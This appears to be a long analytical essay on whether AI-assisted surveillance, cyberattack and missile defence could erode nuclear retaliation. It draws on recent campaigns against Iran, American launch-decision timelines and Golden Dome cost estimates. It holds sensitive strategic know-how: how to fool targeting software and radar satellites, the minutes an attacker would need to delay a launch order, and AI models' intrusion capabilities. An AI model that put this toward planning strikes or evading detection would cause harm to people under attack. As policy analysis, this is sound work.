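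*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, examined how many satellites an attacker would need to strike mobile missile launchers successfully. MacDonald simulated how often different constellations would detect the launchers, modelled how the searcher's uncertainty about their location grew between detections, and calculated how an attacker would cover the areas where they could be with warheads. He found that tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He thought such a system was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, because the defender could defeat it with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

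In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers continuously. But he did not think the launchers were certain to survive, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

Radar satellites have become much cheaper since then. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but each one images only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the Budget Office's design. Matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones and cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the cost per square kilometre has fallen only modestly so far. But a large fleet of small satellites returns to the same place more often, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

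### How AI narrows the search

A constellation of that size would produce far more images than people could examine. Image-recognition software trained on labelled examples of launchers can sort them. The software's speed matters because the launcher keeps moving during the analysis. Suppose a radar satellite takes seven minutes to image an area, analysts take 30 minutes to find the launcher, and a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive. In those 57 minutes, the circle in which the launcher could be grows to about 7,100 square kilometres. If software does the analysts' work in one minute, the circle grows to only about 1,700 square kilometres.

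AI can also rule out places where the launcher is unlikely to be. A program could combine the launcher's last known position with road maps, the weight limits of bridges, past exercises and the movements of supply trucks, then direct satellites or drones to search the most likely hiding places first. The US military has funded research on using AI to spot preparations for missile launches in North Korea and elsewhere.

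Searching a smaller area also reduces false alarms. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if there were a million other vehicles for each launcher, a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of them for launchers could report about 100 false targets for every real one. If other evidence narrowed the search to an area with 5,000 vehicles, the same program would report one false target in every two searches.

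That level of accuracy is hard to achieve in a war. The US Air Force trained one experimental program on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved greatly since reports of that test appeared in 2021, but realistic examples are still scarce. A state may never practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, in which case a rival cannot train its software on them or know how well the software would work.

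### Hiding launchers and exposing them

Netting can hide a launcher from cameras, and radar-absorbing material can weaken its echo. Searchers can respond by combining different sensors. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets SAR Electro Optical and AI Fusion* argues that a target now has to defeat several kinds of sensor at once, which makes hiding much more complicated.

The owner can also build decoys or make real launchers look like ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the sharpest satellite images, an analyst could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. A searcher might do better by watching a missile base continuously and following every lorry that left it, but would lose the launcher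 if it passed through a tunnel or a busy depot.

Some disguises target the software itself. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see may cause a program to misclassify it, and researchers have altered real stop signs to fool the software in self-driving cars. A pattern designed to fool one program often fools others, so the defender does not need a copy of the attacker's software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed ways to protect software against such tricks. However, no known trick works against every program, and a crew hiding a launcher could not check whether its disguise had worked.

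The defender can also jam radar satellites. A satellite's signal has to reach the ground and return, while a jammer's signal travels only one way and can easily drown out the echo. *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022) describes a wide range of electronic warfare systems that protect Russia's mobile ICBMs. A jammer may reveal that something valuable is nearby, but the defender can also jam radar over empty forests. It could deploy hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every real one and use AI to generate convincing radio traffic for them.

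The defender could also attack the satellites. Russia and China have developed weapons for this, and American officials expect both to use them early in a war. A large constellation is harder to disable because it can lose many satellites and still work, and its owner can launch replacements.

Tunnels protect launchers from observation and attack, but a launcher has to come out to fire, and a tunnel has only a few exits. An attacker can watch those exits, bomb them shut or mine the roads outside.

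### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scud ballistic missiles, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. In *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock recounts the attempt to stop them, drawing on the official Gulf War Air Power Survey. American-led forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers, although Iraq probably had only about 36. After the war, the US Defense Intelligence Agency could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Almost all the reported kills seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles.

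In a test before the 1991 Gulf War, American crews had less than a 50 per cent chance of finding a launcher even when they had its exact coordinates. During the war, pilots saw a Scud launch on 42 occasions but could track the site well enough to attack it on only eight of them. Bad weather made the search harder, and Iraqi crews often fired under low cloud.

The hunt did slow Iraq's launches, from 49 missiles in the first ten days to 39 in the remaining month. The survey attributes the drop to danger and disruption on the roads, since few if any launchers had been lost.

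Scholars who think mobile nuclear forces are vulnerable have long objected that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to how well a great power could find them. Long and Green, who studied the tracking of mobile missiles as well as Soviet submarines, argued that a great power would spend years gathering intelligence on a nuclear rival and put far more effort into finding its launchers than went into finding Scuds. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is a closer comparison.

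### Iran in 2025

Israel prepared for that campaign for years. On the first night it struck Iran's air defences, and CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* describes how Israeli agents helped by launching drones and missiles from inside the country. Israeli armed drones could then stay over the parts of Iran that mattered throughout the 12-day war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) reports that the drones found and struck numerous mobile launchers, some when they were about to fire. If a drone can attack within a minute, a launcher can move less than a kilometre before the attack, and the drone's camera can follow it.

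Israel never gave a consistent figure for how many launchers it destroyed. The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* gives a military estimate of about 250, or two-thirds of the total, with about 100 left. The Jerusalem Post reported that other senior officers put the share at about 50 per cent, and L'Orient Today's *Israeli army releases assessment of its 'achievements' in war with Iran* reports an official claim of nearly half. The Insider visually confirmed the loss of fewer than 100 Iranian weapons systems and vehicles of all kinds. That number is a minimum, because many destroyed launchers would never appear in a public photograph.

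### Iran in 2026

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, this time with the United States taking part from the start, and lasted until a ceasefire on 7 April. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that Iranian crews prepared their missiles inside tunnels, which took at least an hour, then drove out to fire. They needed as little as ten minutes at a prepared site, and up to 30 minutes longer on a roadside or in a field. Drones caught many crews leaving the tunnels. When a missile launched, satellites detected its heat and sent the launch position to nearby aircraft and drones.

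At first the campaign seemed very successful. According to American figures, Iranian missile launches fell by almost 90 per cent in four days. Within about ten days Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers, and outside analysts thought Iran might have 100 to 200 left. The missile specialist Fabian Hoffmann, writing for the think tank CEPA at about that time, called the 2025 campaign arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers in large numbers and thought the new one was repeating its success.

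These figures also cast doubt on the earlier ones. If Iran had only about 100 launchers in June 2025, it must have built, bought or repaired at least 300 more in eight months. Israel more likely overestimated its success in 2025, in the later figures, or in both.

Progress then slowed. The Israeli military estimated on 11 March that it had destroyed two-thirds of the launchers (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the number of launchers had hardly changed after a week of intensive bombing.

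In early April, American intelligence judged that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Israel thought only 20 to 25 per cent were operational. Much of the difference came from launchers trapped underground, which Israel left out of its count and the Americans may have included. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) quoted an American official who put the surviving share at about 75 per cent. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) gives about 70 per cent.

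Iran had by then reopened about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. The United States had few bombs able to destroy such sites and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so it had only blocked the entrances to many of them. Digging out buried launchers may not fully explain the higher estimates, because the April figure may already have included those launchers. All the American figures come from anonymous officials, and the White House disputed them.

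Months later, the United States still could not count Iran's missiles with much confidence. In November, *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (World Israel News, 2026) reported an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500.

The campaign suppressed Iranian fire much more effectively than it destroyed launchers. Fear of drones and blocked tunnels kept many crews from firing, as dangerous roads had done in Iraq. Suppression is valuable in a conventional war, where a launcher may fire many times, but it is much less useful in a nuclear first strike, because a launcher that stays hidden for a week can still destroy a city.

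### AI and the Minab school strike

It is unclear how much AI contributed to the hunt. The Irish Times and Hoffmann explain its early success without mentioning AI, and Hoffmann gives much of the credit to drones and intelligence gathered before the war. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites unnamed experts who think AI-assisted analysis and better sensors greatly reduced the time between finding a launcher and striking it.

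The United States certainly used AI for targeting more generally. Its Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, grew out of a 2017 project to analyse drone footage from Iraq and Syria. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. That total does not show how many launchers Maven found.

One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did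 not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

The attackers hit a school even though a school stays in one place and is much easier to identify than a disguised launcher. If outdated intelligence was the cause, faster analysis would not have prevented the mistake and might have left people less time to notice it.

### Why Russia and China would be harder

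The United States and Israel could keep drones over Iran because they had destroyed much of its air defence. They could not count on keeping drones over Russia or China, and without them they would depend much more on satellites and on missiles that take 20 minutes or more to arrive. Russia is about ten times the size of Iran, and China nearly six times. Iran's missiles reach about 2,000 kilometres, so crews aiming at Israel had to fire from in or near the western half of the country, but a mobile ICBM can reach the United States from almost anywhere in Russia.

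Time is an even larger difference. The 2026 campaign against Iran lasted more than five weeks, and the attackers could learn from their mistakes because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Russia could retaliate within minutes of the first explosion. Even if a single strike matched the results Israel claimed for the whole campaign, about 40 of Russia's 198 mobile ICBM launchers could still fire.

Some differences favour the attacker. It could use nuclear warheads, which do not need to land close to a launcher, and it could strike while most launchers were still in their garrisons. Using Wu's model, CSIS estimated that very few of China's mobile ICBMs would survive such an attack if they were at peacetime alert. If China dispersed them first, an American strike in the 2030s might still leave no more than 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. That estimate assumes that American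 surveillance keeps improving. The strike would use so many warheads that the United States might not have enough left to deter Russia.

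## Blocking the order to retaliate

An attacker that cannot find every submarine and mobile launcher could still escape retaliation if the surviving crews never received an order to fire. Delaying the order could also help the attacker by giving it time to destroy more weapons before they could be launched. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, so retaliation depends on the president or a successor being alive and able to communicate.

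### From warning to launch

The American launch procedure is the best documented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the United States would launch on warning of a Russian intercontinental missile attack.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
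| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command explains the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Crews check the codes and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | ICBMs leave their silos |
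| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin firing |

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that the order to retaliate is only about 150 characters long. It gives the war plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need. Each squadron of 50 ICBMs has five launch crews, and any two of them can fire all 50 missiles, so an attacker would have to stop at least four crews from acting to prevent a launch.

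Blair's timetable gives the president about seven minutes to decide. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates two or three minutes at best, because ruling out a false alarm takes up so much of the missiles' half-hour flight.

A submarine close to shore leaves even less time. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, estimates that its missiles could arrive in 15 minutes. In the timetable above, about ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the last ICBM leaving its silo, so the president would have to decide by the fifth minute, at about the time the first call came through. The 2018 article also estimates that all 400 ICBMs could be launched within five minutes of the order, which would move the deadline to the tenth minute.

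Launch on warning works only if every step finishes before the warheads land. Even in an intercontinental attack, a delay of five to eight minutes would leave every American ICBM in its silo when the first warheads exploded. An attacker could therefore gain a great deal by delaying the order slightly.

The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that this gives the president more time and reduces the risk of retaliating over a false alarm. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that American commanders never really accepted this option during the Cold War. But launching quickly matters mainly for bombers and missiles in silos. Blair points out that submarines can wait months for an order.

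### Killing leaders and destroying command posts

If an attack killed the president, authority would pass to a successor, but officers would still have to find that person and set up a secure connection. They might have trouble doing this. Blair reports that during exercises and real alerts in the decade before 2018, key advisers often failed to join the emergency call in time. Secure communications are also far less reliable when the president is travelling.

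The United States has several backups for its command posts. If the Pentagon's command centre stops working, Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska can send the order instead. Aircraft can also stand in for both. E-4Bs, which are converted Boeing 747s, move between randomly chosen bases, and one is always ready to take off within minutes. The smaller E-6B can relay orders to submarines and bombers, and can launch ICBMs itself if the underground crews cannot.

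In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts and target airborne ones. But the Earth's curvature prevents a ground radar from detecting an aircraft flying at 10 kilometres from more than about 400 kilometres away. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI would add little against these, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. However, a surviving bunker still needs a working cable or antenna to send an order.

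Iran's experience suggests that killing commanders may delay retaliation only briefly. In the first hours of its June 2025 campaign, Israel killed the chief of Iran's armed forces and the commander of its missile force. Iran fired its first large salvo of missiles that evening. A nuclear-armed great power would probably have prepared more carefully for the loss of its commanders, although it would also face a much more destructive attack.

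### Disabling satellites

Without its infrared satellites, the United States would have to rely on five ground radar stations to detect an attack. These have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle. Losing the satellites would therefore shorten the warning by about nine minutes, which is more than Blair allows for the president's decision. It would also remove one of the two independent kinds of evidence that the United States requires to confirm an attack.

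However, the sudden loss of several warning satellites would itself alert the defender. The defender could then disperse its mobile launchers and get its bombers into the air, which would make a first strike harder.

American lawmakers warned in 2024 about intelligence that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once, probably including some of Russia's own. AI might improve weapons that target satellites more selectively, but nuclear powers can spread the work of one satellite across hundreds of smaller ones.

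The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that American launch orders can travel by landline and on a variety of radio frequencies as well as by communication satellite. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent channels would have only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five.

### Cyberattack and the abilities of AI models

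Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and control. The American network consists of more than 150 systems. An intruder might be able to disable warning sensors or interrupt orders.

This danger began to look more immediate in June 2026. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes a test Anthropic ran with American intelligence agencies. According to an unnamed official, Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim, attributed to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The unnamed official cautioned that finding a weakness within hours does not mean the model could exploit it in that time.

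A classified network is not necessarily a nuclear command network. Knight-Boyle writes that the older American nuclear command systems were largely invulnerable to cyberattack because they were not connected to the internet. One used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. An AI model may have little information about such rare equipment, and a purely analogue link has no software to attack.

Isolation does not fully protect a system, though. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. The United States is also replacing its old equipment, and Knight-Boyle expects the new systems to be more vulnerable to cyberattack.

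Tests on simulated industrial equipment may be a closer comparison than tests on office networks, because industrial systems are more specialised. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, could not complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that by mid-May Mythos had completed it in about three out of ten attempts.

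That was rapid progress, and later models will probably do better. But a 30 per cent success rate is much more useful to a criminal, who can keep trying, than to a state planning a first strike. If the state had to break into five independent systems at the same moment, with a 30 per cent chance of success against each, its chance of breaking into all five would be about one in 400. Even with a 95 per cent chance against each, it would have a 23 per cent chance of failing.

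### "Left of launch" operations

American officials call action against missiles before they take off "left of launch", because a timeline of an attack runs from left to right. Karako's *The Missile Defeat Review in Context* quotes a 2014 statement in which the heads of the US Army and Navy called for a missile defence strategy that included left-of-launch and other "non-kinetic" methods. Non-kinetic methods, such as jamming and cyberattack, do not physically hit the target. Karako thinks they are unlikely to replace interceptors.

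Officials have said little in public about how such operations would work. ISS Tracker's *Countering missile threats left of launch* quotes an official who wants AI to help process data on possible missile threats quickly and expects cyberspace to be the main area of conflict before a launch.

The best-known possible case is North Korea. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had, three years earlier, ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile tests. Many of the tests then failed, but new missiles often fail without sabotage, so outsiders could not tell whether the attacks had worked.

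Disrupting a test is also far less provocative than disabling an arsenal. North Korea could lose a test missile without concluding that a nuclear war had begun. Russia would probably see a similar operation against its deployed missiles as the start of a first strike.

### The problem of testing a cyberweapon

A state cannot safely test a cyberweapon on a rival's nuclear network, because the rival might discover the intrusion and repair the weakness, or might think an attack had begun. Winter-Levy explains that the attacker has to practise on a copy of the network, which is only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about it. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, and they could accept partial success. But an attack on nuclear command and control has to work the first time, against equipment the attacker may never have seen.

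The attacker also has to keep its access until the day of the attack, and any change to the network might remove that access. The defender may notice the signal if the attacker's hidden program reports back, but without reports the attacker cannot be sure that the program still works.

AI could build more realistic copies of a network, or adapt an attack to unexpected equipment. This would make rehearsal less important, but a leader would then have to risk the country's survival on an AI program adapting correctly during the attack.

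Leaders who ignore these doubts could be especially dangerous. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a cyber-nuclear wargame with 580 players and found that overconfidence in a cyberweapon encouraged players to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of cyber vulnerabilities, which did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

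### How AI helps the defender

The defender can inspect its own software and test repairs on its own equipment, while an attacker must work from incomplete intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes British government advice on using AI to find errors in a network's settings and map an intruder's possible paths. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), the United States is already adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command system, although using AI in nuclear operations is not a high priority for the Pentagon.

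In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long also suggests using AI to reroute messages when an attack has damaged the communications network. He compares this to packet switching, a way of sending data that engineers developed partly to survive such damage and that now underlies the internet.

Finding weaknesses helps the defender only if it can repair them in time. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI can find flaws in military networks and work out how to exploit them in hours, while defenders have to test each repair and keep their systems running. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers overall, but will also expose flaws that intelligence agencies have secretly exploited for years. A state could then lose access to a rival's network just before needing it.

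Nuclear command networks should be easier to protect than most military networks, because they are smaller and their owners can spend heavily on each part. But their defenders need access to the best AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) mentions a report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

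### Retaliation without a central order

A state can also arrange for retaliation to go ahead after its leaders are dead. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, according to Blair, but the United States cut back this practice at the end of the Cold War. American crews now need codes that only the Pentagon and the alternate command centres hold. This helps prevent an unauthorised launch, but an attacker who silenced every command centre could leave working submarines unable to fire.

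Britain relies less on its command centres because each of its missile submarines carries a "letter of last resort" written by the serving prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter and follows its instructions. The letter may order retaliation or forbid it. An enemy cannot know which, so it cannot count on escaping retaliation by destroying the government.

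The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system also known as the Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, while Long calls it semi-automated. According to Long, once someone had activated the system and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. According to other accounts, these conditions included signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and officers in a bunker still had to carry out the launch. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

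Long thinks Soviet leaders chose this system because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust the military enough to delegate authority. Under such a system, killing the leadership can be counterproductive, because it may remove the only people who could have decided against retaliation.

### How long the attacker would need

The delay an attacker needs depends on which weapons it is trying to destroy. A few minutes could be enough to catch ICBMs in their silos, although the attacker would still have to destroy hundreds of them. Finding mobile launchers already dispersed could take weeks, as the 2026 campaign against Iran showed, and finding submarines could take months by Stefanick's estimates.

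It would be very hard to block communications for as long as a submarine can wait to retaliate. Suppose an attacker has cut every channel, and the defender has a 10 per cent chance each hour of restoring one. The chance that the defender still can't send an order is about 8 per cent after a day and almost zero after a week. Repairs after a real nuclear attack could be much slower, but a submarine could still act on an order that arrived late.

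Winter-Levy therefore sees cyberattack mainly as a way to delay retaliation while the attacker strikes the weapons themselves. The same is true of killing leaders or disabling satellites. None of these methods destroys the weapons, so the attacker would have to keep every surviving crew from firing until it had found and destroyed their weapons. Even a short delay could be serious for China, which stores most of its warheads away from their launchers and has noisier submarines than the United States.

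## Intercepting the missiles that survive

A missile defence that would barely reduce a full nuclear attack might stop a large share of the warheads that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors for hitting ICBM warheads in space, and they have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, or 55 per cent, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). If Russia fired all 1,796 of its deployed warheads, 44 interceptors with that hit rate would destroy about 24, little more than 1 per cent. If a first strike left China with 30 warheads, close to CSIS's upper estimate for an attack on its dispersed mobile launchers in the 2030s, the same interceptors would destroy about 20 of them, assuming the warheads carried no decoys.

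Ten missiles that get past a defence could still destroy ten cities. A defence against nuclear missiles has to be almost perfect to give real protection, and it has to work against a state that has had years to plan how to beat it.

### Boost, midcourse and re-entry

A defence can try to hit a missile during any of the three phases of its flight. The times below are for an ICBM flying from North Korea to the United States.

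| Phase | Time available | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the rocket engines burn | 3–5 minutes | Reaching the missile in time |
| Midcourse, while the warhead coasts through space | 20–30 minutes | Telling the warhead from decoys and debris |
| Re-entry, as the warhead falls through the atmosphere | Under a minute | Each interceptor protects only a small area |

During boost, the missile's exhaust is easy to see, and one hit can stop all its warheads and decoys. But an interceptor based on land, a ship or an aircraft usually has to launch within about 500 kilometres of the point where it will hit the missile, and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. Most of Russia and much of China are too far from any safe launch site. The interceptor must also hit the missile's dim body instead of its bright exhaust. Even after a hit, the warhead may survive and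 fall short, perhaps on another country.

In midcourse, the warhead follows a predictable path and the defence may have time for several attempts. But the retaliating state can release dozens of metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The empty balloons keep pace with the one carrying the warhead because there is no air in space to slow them down. The state can also explode a nuclear weapon in space to blind the defence's sensors. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the main American tracking radars could not follow objects behind it.

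The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors that wait until then have to be very fast and based close to the target. They could protect a command post or a single city, but covering a whole country would take a great many sites.

### How many warheads get through

If M warheads arrive, the defence fires n interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a chance h of hitting, the average number that get through is

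L = M × (1 − h)^n

With 50 missiles carrying one warhead each, two interceptors per warhead and a 55 per cent hit rate, L is 50 × 0.45², or about ten. The table shows the effect of adding interceptors if each one hits or misses independently.

| Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Average number getting through | Chance of stopping all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | about 1 in 80,000 |
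| 4 | 200 | 2 | 12% |
| 6 | 300 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 8 | 400 | 0.1 | 92% |

Decoys make these results much worse. Suppose each of the 50 missiles releases four decoys that the defence cannot tell from the warhead. The defence now faces 250 objects, and its 100 interceptors are enough for one shot at only 40 per cent of them. On average, the interceptors destroy 11 warheads and 39 get through. The defence would need 500 interceptors to have two shots at every object again.

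Interceptors may also fail together, because they share a design and depend on the same radars. Suppose a common fault has a 20 per cent chance of making every interceptor miss, and each interceptor otherwise has a 69 per cent chance of hitting. The overall hit rate is still 55 per cent, but with two interceptors per warhead, about 14 warheads get through on average, instead of the ten expected if interceptors failed independently. Adding interceptors cannot bring the average below ten, because all 50 warheads get through in one case out of five.

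### The American test record

The 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, belong to a system called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Because they are unreliable, the United States would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, so all 44 could engage only about ten objects. Even with four shots at each of ten warheads and no decoys, there would be a one in three chance that at least one warhead got through.

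The 55 per cent hit rate may overstate how well the interceptors would perform in a real attack. Only two of the tests used targets that imitated warheads from intercontinental-range missiles. In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and the engineers had programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2010 study by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, found that interceptors had a good record under conditions that often did not test their ability to pick out the warhead.

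The Pentagon's own testing office is more positive and thinks the system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Pentagon plans to add 21 new interceptors from about 2028, each carrying several "kill vehicles", the parts that steer into the target. The programme will cost about $18 billion, or more than half a billion dollars per interceptor.

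Israel's defences have a better record, but against easier targets. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half of them failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. The defenders had advance warning, and the missiles were much slower than ICBMs. Even if defenders intercepted 80 per cent of 50 nuclear warheads, ten would get through.

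### Keeping interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in orbit could reach missiles during their boost phase over the middle of Russia or China. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most would be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off.

The American Physical Society assumes that an orbiting interceptor can reach a slow-burning North Korean missile up to about 1,000 kilometres away, which means it covers a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometres. If the interceptors are spread evenly between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, they pass over an area about 115 times as large, so on average only one in 115 is in range at any moment. The United States would need at least 400 interceptors to ensure that at least one is always in range.

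North Korea's newer Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel and finishes its boost in about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15. An interceptor therefore has little more than half the flight time and can cover only about a quarter of the area, so the minimum number of interceptors rises to 1,600.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
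|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum figures because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that Alaska and the northern cities of the United States are left undefended.

The same problem applies to a great power's surviving missiles. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 solid-fuelled missiles and can fire them in quick succession. If their motors burned for as long as the Hwasong-18's, stopping them all would take more than 25,000 interceptors, even with automatic firing. Many of the interceptors would have to fly in more northerly orbits to cover the Barents Sea.

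The United States has tried before to develop small, self-guided interceptors that would orbit the Earth. The plan, called Brilliant Pebbles, grew out of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan began in 1983 in the hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete. Each interceptor would have had its own sensors, so it would not have needed other satellites to find its target. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2025), the Soviet Union collapsed just as work on production hardware was starting, and the United States turned to defences against shorter-range missiles. High costs and technical problems had also weakened political support.

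*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes the current American plan as more or less Brilliant Pebbles again, 35 years later. Launching satellites is now far cheaper, and SpaceX's Starlink network alone has more than 10,000. But the share of interceptors in range at any moment depends on their orbits and speed, not on the price of a launch. Lair and colleagues calculate that the United States would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat.

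### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has begun with more modest goals. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to kill American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026).

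Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system able to do roughly what Trump's order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods, and probably different systems, since the Pentagon has not told the budget office what it plans to build. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) cites an estimate of $3.6 trillion for a more expansive version.

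Orbital interceptors make up most of the budget office's total. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes its reasoning. To engage ten missiles at once, the United States would keep 7,800 interceptors in orbit at $22 million each. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, and replacing nearly 1,600 a year would cost about $35 billion annually. Over 20 years, the interceptors would cost $743 billion. Launches would account for less than 5 per cent of that, so cheaper rockets would save little. The budget office also thinks Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

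The orbital interceptors may never enter service. Twelve companies are competing to develop them, with flight tests due to begin in 2027. In August Guetlein said all 12 had passed the first round of ground tests. But at the end of November, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said the Pentagon had dropped five companies from parts of the competition for performing poorly in that round. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but is still competing to build the hardware. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to El Financiero's *Musk se queda fuera de la ‘Cúpula Dorada’* (2026). Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* reports that a Senate committee has already cut the 2027 request for Golden Dome from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion.

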